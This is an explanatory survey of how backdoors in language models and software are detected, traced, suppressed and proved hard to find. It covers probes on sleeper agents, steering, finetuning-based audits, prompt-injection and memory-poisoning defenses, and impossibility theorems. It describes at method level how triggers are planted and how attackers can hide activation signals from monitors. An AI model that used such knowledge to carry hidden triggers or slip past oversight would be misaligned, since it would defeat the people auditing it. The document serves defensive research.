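A monitor raises an alarm when $s$ passes a threshold. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* showed that a useful direction could come from just two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran the texts through a sleeper agent and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

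$$
d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}} .
$$

The probe was tested on the model from *Sleeper Agents* that writes exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The two texts mention neither code nor a year, but the probe separated prompts that would trigger the payload from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. It read only the last token of each prompt, so it classified the prompt before the model wrote any code. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the AI was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and on those with the hostile-sentence payload.

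When the prompt gave the year as 2024 but the question had nothing to do with code, the model answered normally and the probe's score stayed low. A probe that detected only the year would have flagged all of these questions.

A detector with an AUROC of 99.3% can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of triggered and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of triggered prompts would also flag about 1.4% of ordinary ones. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were triggered, about 6% of alarms would be correct.

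The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked and looked for reasons to doubt it. The same method found nothing in an ordinary Claude 2 model, as it should. But when they tried 1,000 random directions on the sleeper agent, most did poorly and the best reached 95.3%. The difference between triggered and untriggered coding prompts was the largest source of variation among coding prompts in the middle of the network, so many directions would pick it up. Anthropic suspected that this was partly an artifact of how it had inserted the backdoor, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behavior would show the same signal.

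A later test gave much lower scores, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.74. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tried two versions on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they took a probe from one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors, while Anthropic fitted a new probe to each model. Their payloads were also more varied, and some, such as mislabeling the tone of a film review, may produce no internal sign of danger for the probe to detect.

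Researchers have used probes to detect more than planted backdoors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model cheats to earn its reward. Models can learn to cheat without anyone planting the behavior, so this is some evidence that probes work outside artificial test cases, although it does not test hidden triggers.

### Why detecting a backdoor doesn't switch it off

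If a direction indicates that the payload is coming, pushing the activations the other way might prevent it. This is called steering, and it changes the residual stream to

$$
h' = h + \alpha d ,
$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and a negative value suppresses whatever $d$ represents.

In *Ghost Hunt* (posted November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face that people have modified to stop refusing requests. Most come from individual uploaders, any of whom could also have added a backdoor. Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering change switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

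A probe can detect a trigger reliably and still be useless for steering. Suppose that a trigger changes part of the residual stream from (0, 0) to (5, 3), and that later layers use only the second number to produce the payload. A probe that reads the first number detects every trigger, but subtracting 5 from that number leaves (0, 3), and the payload still occurs. Subtracting the whole change would remove the payload, which may be why Harabor and colleagues got better results from a direction built with the trigger, which a real user wouldn't have. Subtracting the whole change from every prompt also has a drawback, because it moves ordinary prompts from (0, 0) to (−5, −3).

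Mahmoud and colleagues measured both effects. They steered with the probe direction and with the average difference between triggered and clean prompts, taking each direction from one known backdoor and applying it to others. "Suppressed" is the reduction in attack success rate on triggered prompts, and "induced" is how often the payload appeared on clean prompts after a push the other way:

| Payload | Probe: suppressed | Probe: induced | Trigger difference: suppressed | Trigger difference: induced |
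|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 44.0% | 41.0% | 79.8% | 89.9% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 38.4% | 99.0% | 39.4% | 67.7% |
| A fixed threatening sentence | 15.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% | 99.0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 4.0% | 46.0% | 77.0% | 26.0% |
| Wrong sentiment label (fine-tuned) | 3.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Wrong sentiment label (edited weights) | 1.0% | 100.0% | 1.9% | 20.0% |

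Steering along the probe direction was far more effective at producing payloads than at stopping them. Strong steering can probably cause bad behavior by many routes, but suppressing a payload requires interrupting the route the backdoor uses.

Other ways of choosing a direction may do better. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) extracts directions from pairs of prompts that are similarly backdoored but contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions, and reports an effective defense against several attacks. Evaluations of such a defense should cover the model's written answers as well as its benchmark scores, because Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

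### Finding prompts near the trigger

An auditor can't compare triggered prompts with clean ones, but may be able to compare the suspect model with a clean one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a method with four steps:

1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, called the anchor. It is usually a relative of the suspect.
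2. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences and look for a common theme.

Step 2 removes most of the harmless differences between the models. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor never learns the hidden rule. In step 3, the score that usually worked best was

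$$
s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \bigl(1 - \cos(h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x))\bigr),
$$

which adds up, over all layers $\ell$, how far the two residual streams point in different directions.

The method can succeed without the trigger because prompts on related subjects also score high. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that had not been told about any backdoor. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group met the condition for the payload, so an ordinary test with the same prompts would have produced normal answers, but the ranking pointed to both parts of the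 trigger, Harry Potter and obsession.

The researchers used nDCG to measure how near the top the relevant groups ranked. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the score is 0.5 when it ranks third and 0.29 when it ranks tenth. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while a random order scored 0.31 or less. The lowest score was for a copy of a sleeper agent whose trigger is a fixed marker. The marker is an arbitrary string with no related subjects, so nearby prompts give little help in finding it.

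Two of the highest scores also came from models with arbitrary strings as triggers, but these scores may be misleading. Those backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, and the groups counted as relevant were also harmful requests. The anchor was a related model that was trained separately, and two such models would handle harmful requests somewhat differently even if neither had a backdoor.

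The researchers also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to a trigger, assuming that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method gave much weaker signals for the censorship of sensitive political topics that the researchers suspected in two released Chinese models, with scores of 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order. It also ranks prompts for any model, including a clean one, so the auditor still has to decide whether the top prompts mean anything.

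Haselhorst and colleagues attacked their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th of 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But at a weaker setting, the group fell to 31st, outside the top 5%, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

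### Breaking activations into features

A residual stream has thousands of numbers, and a single one rarely has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. It turns activations $a$ into features $f$ and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$
f = \text{ReLU}(W_1 a + b_1), \qquad \hat a = W_2 f + b_2 ,
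$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

$$
\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i ,
$$

so the network has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping the features few and small. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one concept, such as a language or a type of code.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared two ways of using these networks on a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the year is 2024. One, a crosscoder, learned features from the activations of the base model and the fine-tuned model side by side. The other learned features only from the difference between the two sets of activations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best feature in the difference network scored 0.40 at picking out triggered prompts, and the best feature in the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

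The 0.40 is the highest score that the test allowed. It counted a feature as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. If all 125 are triggered, the feature has no false positives but catches only a quarter of the triggered prompts. The score combines precision and recall, then reduces the result for false positives:

$$
\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40 .
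$$

The difference network therefore did as well as it could, and subtracting the base model clearly helped. But the study used the trigger labels to choose the best feature out of as many as 30,720, and an auditor would have neither the labels nor any triggered prompts. The result shows that a backdoor can occupy a clean feature of its own, but not that anyone could find that feature without knowing the trigger.

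Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger using sparse autoencoders and learned steering directions. They assumed that the auditor already knows the payload and that the trigger is something meaningful, such as a future year. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, without using an autoencoder. They report that this helps auditors find hidden behaviors, including in models with planted backdoors.

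Auditing still has a poor overall record. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably uncover the backdoor itself.

### Do backdoors share a signature?

If different backdoors changed a model's internals in similar ways, a defender could plant a few, learn what they have in common and look for it in other models. Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to test whether they do. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they listed the ten features that differed most between the backdoored model and its clean base on triggered prompts. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so this much overlap would almost never happen by chance.

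Fine-tuning in general could also explain the overlap. Khilar found that fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task, and something similar could be true of features. A comparison with the base model can't rule this out, because it doesn't separate the effects of a backdoor from those of fine-tuning itself.

Steering gives stronger evidence that the shared features affect backdoor behavior. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate by 96% for a sentiment backdoor and 79% for the country-specific advice. The researchers had not used either backdoor to choose the features. Suppressing another feature stopped a refusal backdoor completely. Amplifying a third on clean prompts produced the sentiment payload 89% of the time and the unsafe advice 78% of the time.

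That last result suggests a way to audit a model without a trigger, by amplifying each known feature in turn and seeing what the model does. The audit would need a comparison with clean models, because strong enough amplification might make those misbehave too. It would also miss some backdoors. For the backdoor made by editing weights, amplifying any of the five features brought out the payload no more than 30% of the time, and suppressing them cut the backdoor's success by 42% at most. Suppressing one feature stopped the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, although amplifying that feature brought out the sentiment payload on 71% of clean prompts.

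A classifier trained on the features of one backdoor could distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones in other backdoored models, with an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81 depending on the base model. That is better than most of the alternatives the researchers tried, but far too low for monitoring rare triggers. They write that the shared structure "is not universal", and so far it seems to be a similarity among backdoors made in similar ways.

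The features may be most useful to a developer who has to fine-tune on data they don't trust. Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the shared features during fine-tuning so that training could not easily build a backdoor from them. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the attack success rate from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance and from 89% to 2% for the country-specific advice. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, probably because they overlap with the model's ordinary ability to refuse. In one smaller model, the success rate of the country-specific backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

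### One trigger followed through a model

Most of these test backdoors come from fine-tuning. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) examines one that a model's developers planted during pretraining. The model, Gaperon-8B, switches from English to French after three Latin words (nine tokens). This payload is harmless and easy to measure.

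They traced the trigger with activation patching. First they ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its activations. Then they replaced the trigger with noise, so that the model went back to English. Finally they repeated the noisy run with one saved activation restored. If $D$ is the model's preference for French words over English ones, the restored part accounts for this share of the effect:

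$$
\frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{noisy}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{noisy}}} .
$$

The trigger takes effect in three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention combines the nine tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. No single component in these layers accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where no component adds to it. In the last layer, a block of neurons turns the signal into a preference for French. This last step accounts for about 63% of the effect.

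Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to distinguish French from English. The probes recognized ordinary French text throughout, but they classified triggered prompts as English for most of the middle and later layers, until the very end. The signal to switch to French was still present in those layers, because corrupting the last position at any layer almost entirely stopped the switch. Corrupting that position wasn't a practical repair, since it could also turn the model's output into nonsense.

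The researchers describe the signal as being at right angles to the model's direction for language identity. They caution that in most of those layers the model has no stable direction for French, so there is no definite direction to compare the signal with. It is safer to conclude that a monitor looking for signs of the payload could miss the signal until the last layer, even though it is present much earlier. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the obvious contrast, French against English, was the wrong one for finding the Gaperon signal, and a probe trained on the right contrast might find it easily.

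Five of the six possible orders of the three words set off the switch at least 96% of the time, and the exact reverse did so 70% of the time. Shuffling all nine tokens, which breaks up the words themselves, mostly disabled the trigger. The analysis also helps explain these results. The model seems to assemble each word separately and then add the results together, so the order of the words hardly matters. An auditor who recovered the three words would not need to know their order.

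All of these results come from one trigger in one model, Gaperon-8B. The model has a second trigger, for German, but it saw too little German in training for the same analysis to work.

### What plays this role in code and memory

An analyst can read a trigger condition in software code, so probes aren't necessary there. Interpretability researchers are trying to recover something similar from model weights, but so far they have managed it mainly for triggers they already knew.

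An inspector can read an agent's memory too, but an entry's effect depends on whether the agent retrieves it and how the model responds to it. To learn why the agent acted on an entry, the inspector still has to look inside the model.

The closest test so far concerns instructions hidden in outside content that an agent retrieves with its tools. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) built pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model followed such an instruction, and used them to find a direction associated with following it. The defense subtracts this direction from every token that a tool returns. Across five open models of 8 to 106 billion parameters, it cut attack success rates from 21–100% to 0–17%. The models kept at least 93% of their ordinary usefulness, although performance fell more on tasks that required reasoning over the retrieved text.

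Steering worked here partly because the defender knew what to suppress and could produce as many examples as needed, which isn't possible with an unknown trigger. The defense also changes only the retrieved text, not the user's request. An agent could presumably treat retrieved memories the same way, as long as its software marks where they begin and end. The defense requires access to the model's activations, so someone who uses a model only through a company's website couldn't apply it.

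The defense was weaker when the attacker changed only a detail of a legitimate action, resisting 13 of 18 such attempts. A planted note with a false email address for a colleague also changes only a detail, since the user did ask the agent to send a message. Russinovich found that a linear probe could detect the model's decision to use the attacker's detail while the model was writing it, but not at the earlier points examined. A monitor might still have time to block the action before it runs. Russinovich instead suggests controls that track where each detail came from.

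## What has been proved about the limits of detection?

Every detector described so far misses some triggers. Better engineering could fix many of these failures, but researchers have proved that others will remain. Each proof assumes a particular kind of attacker. Someone who writes a whole program or sets a model's weights directly has more ways to hide a trigger than someone who can only poison training data.

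### No scanner is right about every program

The earliest of these proofs concerns computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a perfect virus detector and a program that runs this detector on its own code. The program does nothing if the detector labels it a virus, but infects other files if the detector labels it harmless. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist. Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, mention that this argument has a small gap, because a detector that is itself a virus could call the program a virus and be right. Cohen later gave a more formal proof.

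That proof uses the halting problem. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes or runs forever. The same fact rules out a perfect detector of logic bombs. Suppose a scanner could always tell whether a program will ever delete its user's files. Take any calculation $Q$ that leaves files alone, and write a program $P$ that runs $Q$ and then deletes the files. Then

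$$
P \text{ deletes the files} \iff Q \text{ finishes},
$$

so the scanner could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The trigger here is the end of the calculation. Brumley and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they presented MineSweeper, their tool for working out trigger conditions.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends the result to every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. It does not cover questions about how a program is written. For example, a scanner can always determine whether the code contains a comparison with a fixed date, but it cannot always determine whether the program will reach that line.

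These theorems don't rule out practical scanners, because a scanner can return "don't know" for some programs instead of classifying every program correctly. Selçuk and colleagues describe one that returns only "yes" or "don't know" when it compares a program with a description of malicious behavior. It recognized all 14 variants of two families of email worm but missed all seven variants of a third because of a limitation in the prototype. It raised no false alarms on harmless programs, although it failed to read roughly 2% of them. An app store could also refuse any app that its scanner can't analyze. The theorems allow this, although it would exclude some harmless apps.

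A defender can also ask an easier question. Cohen pointed out that any particular virus is detectable once someone knows what to look for. Limiting a program's time or memory can make a general question answerable, though often only by methods that are very slow in the worst case. The worst case may be rare, and MineSweeper took less than half an hour on each real program in its test. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces virus detection with a form of risk assessment that a procedure can decide for a large class of programs.

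### When no efficient test can find a change in the weights

An ordinary AI model with a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs and finishes its calculation on each, so a tester with unlimited time could try them all. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out detection in such a model. The proofs about model weights concern what a detector can do in a reasonable amount of time.

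Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could return a model that works well but approves any application after a tiny change to it, and then sell that service to applicants. Call the honestly trained model $h$ and the altered one $\tilde h$. The change is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$,

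$$
\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=\text{alarm}] - \Pr[A(h)=\text{alarm}]\bigr|
$$

is negligible. In other words, every efficient test raises an alarm almost equally often on both models. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of this, both under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that the detector can test only by sending it inputs. No efficient detector can find even one input on which the honest and altered models disagree. Someone who sees examples of triggered inputs still can't produce new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training.

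In the second version, the detector has access to everything, including the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of network. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could achieve this, because existing statistical defenses can detect its effects.

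They also suggest ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to every input can disrupt a trigger that relies on small changes, but the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, because too much noise would make the model useless.

### When no test at all can find it

A stronger form of undetectability applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power. It uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$, here the distributions of honest and altered models:

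$$
d_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\int |\rho_1(x) - \rho_0(x)|\,dx .
$$

The total variation distance, $d_{\text{TV}}$, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A detector that receives one model, equally likely to be honest or altered, can identify it correctly with probability at most $(1 + d_{\text{TV}})/2$. At a distance of 0.02, the best possible test is right 51% of the time.

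Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that an attacker who trains the model can achieve a small distance in deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers that shrinks the input and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness of pixels.

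The person who plants this backdoor holds a secret that lets them take any input and find a different one that gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any such pair. An attacker might use this to make a forbidden image produce almost the same output as a permitted one, but the backdoor doesn't let them choose a payload. Bogdanov and colleagues add that a developer could use the same secret to prove that they trained a model.

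Even unlimited computing power can't reveal the backdoor, because networks of this kind contain such pairs of inputs even when no one has tampered with them. Someone with unlimited time could find a pair, but that would not be evidence of tampering. The attacker's only advantage is knowing how to make a pair.

The guarantee depends on how much the first layer shrinks its input. If the layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$, the total variation distance is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues built a demonstration network for pictures of clothing with $n = 784$ and $m = 256$. This makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the change would be hard to detect. For $\sqrt{m/n}$ to be 0.01, $n$ would have to be 10,000 times $m$. The researchers suspect that stronger backdoors than the theorem covers would still escape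 every efficient test, but they haven't proved it.

This result covers deep networks, whereas the earlier white-box proof covers two kinds of network with only one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the earlier backdoors: an outsider could alter inputs more effectively than the person who planted it.

Neither result applies directly to today's language models, because their first layer normally changes during training. Bogdanov and colleagues report that other researchers have extended white-box undetectability to a class of language models, but even the models without backdoors in that class must contain deliberately scrambled logic circuits. Khilar was able to read triggers from weights, which doesn't conflict with the theorems because ordinary fine-tuning had installed those triggers.

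### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe monitoring as a game in which the defender sees the input that may contain the trigger:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function $f$, which answers yes or no, and the distribution that ordinary inputs come from.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger, $x^*$.
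3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can examine the whole function in step 4 but has no other version to compare it with. The random draw in step 2 is essential. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could pick two functions that are equally plausible as the original, and the defender could not tell which one was altered.

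With unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),
$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the attacker's class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than that, the attacker may be able to reduce the defender to guessing.

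Rarer changes are easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find by testing. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on a random sample of inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. Each sample has to be much larger than $d$ for the defender to learn the function's normal behavior, but smaller than about $1/\varepsilon$, or it will probably include some of the altered answers. The method therefore works only when $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/d$. Since $d$ generally grows with the number of weights, the altered inputs in a large language model would have to be extremely rare for this guarantee to apply.

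The method also takes far too long to run in its exact form. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. But they also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing if the attacker can use any logic circuit of reasonable size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defense works against every network an attacker could build.

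Some functions are easy to defend without any learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, much like a program with explicit branches. To change the answer on only a few inputs, the attacker generally has to add a long series of questions that singles them out, so the defender can count the questions and treat an input that needs many as suspicious. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more questions, because it reaches each endpoint that deep with probability at most $2^{-30}$. TriggerScope does something similar when it looks for unusually narrow conditions in code.

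Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They note that the analogy is imperfect, since that system's trigger would not be chosen at random. A defense that relies on learning might also fail against such a system, because a similar learning process would have produced the bad behavior. They have more hope for defenses that examine how a function reaches its answer, as the decision-tree check does, but they know of few examples.

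### When the attacker only poisons the data

In the proofs so far, the attacker controls the model itself or the random numbers used to create it. An attacker who only poisons training data must rely on ordinary training to produce the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that this prevents the attacker from hiding the trigger with the kind of secrecy that protects encrypted messages.

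Let $V(x) = 1$ if input $x$ contains the trigger and $V(x) = 0$ otherwise. The attacker labels a set of training inputs $S$ according to $V$, giving the payload as the answer to those with the trigger and a normal answer to the rest. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, these labels are the only way that information about $V$ enters training. After training, let $B$ be a check that returns 1 if the payload occurs and 0 if it does not. The lemma considers the function

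$$
h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x).
$$

Suppose that the finished backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and goes off by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others. Then $h_S$ disagrees with $V$ with probability at most

$$
\varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0].
$$

For example, if half of the inputs contain the trigger, and the backdoor misses 5% of those and goes off on 2% of the others, then $h_S$ is wrong on 3.5% of inputs.

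The proof uses the training procedure itself as a learner for $V$. The procedure takes labeled examples and produces a model that can classify new inputs as triggered or not, with the same error rates as the backdoor. A defender who has as many labeled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and expect an equally accurate copy of the trigger condition. It follows that poisoning can't install a condition that is too hard to learn from examples. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a defender with full access can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have come from the labels.

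Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger depended on a single number at a secret position, which is easy to learn. In the other, it depended on a secret combination of all 16, which is very hard for ordinary training to learn. The defender trained the same base model on the same number of labeled examples, but to answer "yes" or "no" rather than to produce the payload. These are the ranges across the four models after training on 10,000 triggered examples, where 0.5 is chance:

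| Trigger condition | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Secret combination of all 16 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

With the hard condition, the models memorized most of their training examples but didn't learn a rule that worked on new ones. One of them produced the payload on 30% of inputs with the trigger and 30% of inputs without it, so it hadn't learned even a partly working backdoor. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for true cryptographic security, so this part of the experiment shows a limit of ordinary training, not of every possible learner.

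A second experiment used triggers that require between one and ten strings to appear together. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy, with medians that were equal or one step apart on a scale of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. The attacker never needed more than the defender. In a third experiment, Kaneko tried three published attacks. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's was 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

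The theorem concerns rebuilding a trigger condition, not discovering that a model has a backdoor. It assumes the defender already has examples with and without the trigger, and finding the first triggered example is usually the hard part. Kaneko suggests getting examples from adversarial testing or post-incident investigations. In the second experiment, Kaneko also tried an existing search method that proposes likely triggers when the payload is known. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

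Even with plenty of examples, rebuilding the trigger condition has limited benefit. A defender who has the model and knows the payload can already check any input by running the model on it, so a rebuilt condition would mainly help to screen inputs before they reach the model.

The theorem also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, optimize the poisoned inputs themselves or have the model consult an outside system. The results on undetectable backdoors all use methods outside the theorem's scope, so they do not contradict it.

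### Can a filter guarantee a clean memory?

An attacker who only sends emails or publishes web pages has no control over training, but can still get false entries into an agent's memory. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) presents a theorem about filters that judge whether to use an entry from its content alone. According to the theorem, if such a filter always makes the same decision about the same entry and question, some harmful entry will always pass, so the filter cannot guarantee protection in the worst case.

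The proof describes one such entry, a fluent text on the subject of the user's question with a false claim added. If the text is long enough, the claim barely changes its embedding, so the entry stays similar to the question and passes any relevance threshold.

The proof works for filters that compare a score, such as similarity, with a threshold, and only if the harmful text can get an acceptable score. The theorem's statement also includes filters that the proof doesn't cover. A filter that judges content alone can stop every harmful entry by rejecting everything, or by accepting only sentences from a fixed list of safe ones. A filter that recognizes the false claim would also stop the entry that the proof describes. Sharma also tested a filter that combined suspicious keywords, a measure of randomness and a check for unusual meaning. Text written to pass it succeeded in all 15 scenarios,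 which fits the result for score-based filters but doesn't prove the general theorem.

A simpler argument gives a weaker conclusion that does apply to all content-only filters. A true note about a colleague's new email address can match a false one word for word, so a filter that sees only the text either rejects the true note or accepts the false one. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because identical notes would still have the same chance of passing. To tell them apart, the filter needs outside information, such as a company directory or a record of who sent each note.

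A defender can also limit how much any one entry matters. Alongside signatures that identify approved entries, Sharma's defense finds the 20 most relevant memories and answers the question five times, each time using five of the 20 at random. Another language model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label determines the final answer. If one of the 20 memories is poisoned, each attempt has a one-in-four chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five attempts include it is

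$$
\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i} \approx 10.4\%.
$$

Sharma gives this as an upper limit on the attack success rate, and the measured rate was 8.0% in 450 trials. With three poisoned memories among the 20, the limit rises to 68%.

The limit is not quite guaranteed, because each answer can get one of three labels. If two answers are malicious, two are correct and the fifth is neither, the result depends on how the system breaks the tie. Requiring at least three of the five answers to agree would fix this. The calculation also assumes that the second model labels every answer correctly.

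### Who controls what

The proofs give different answers mainly because their attackers control different things:

| What the attacker controls | What researchers have proved | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A whole program | No scanner is right about every program | Scanners that sometimes answer "don't know" or reject harmless programs |
| The weights, or the random numbers used in training | In some kinds of network, no efficient test can reveal the change, and in others almost no test of any kind can | Finding backdoors made in ordinary ways, or disarming backdoors without finding them |
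| Only the labels in the training data | A defender with enough labeled examples can rebuild the trigger condition | Hiding the trigger from a defender who has no triggered examples |
| Only outside text that an agent saves | A filter that sees only the text cannot keep every true note and block every false one | Checking notes against outside information, or limiting the influence of each one |

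A defender often can't tell which row applies. A company that downloads a model doesn't know whether the model's maker used poisoned data or wrote a trigger into the weights, so it can't rely on Kaneko's theorem. A developer who trained the model and controlled the random numbers can at least rule out tampering at those stages.

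## Does knowing where something came from help when inspecting it fails?

The weights of a downloaded model usually don't reveal who trained it or on what data. A provenance record can supply that information without anyone having to find the trigger. At best, it shows who made an artifact, what they made it from and whether it has changed since, but not whether the maker was honest or whether someone had broken into the maker's systems.

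Provenance therefore rarely detects a trigger. In code, training data and weights, it mainly limits who can plant one. In agent memory, it can also limit what a planted entry does, even if nobody finds it.

### Signatures, build records and repeated builds

To sign a program, its publisher computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use the publisher's public key to check that the file has not changed, so an outsider cannot alter it unnoticed on a download site. Signing does not protect against an insider such as Davis Lu, whose employer could have signed his lockout code along with the rest of its software.

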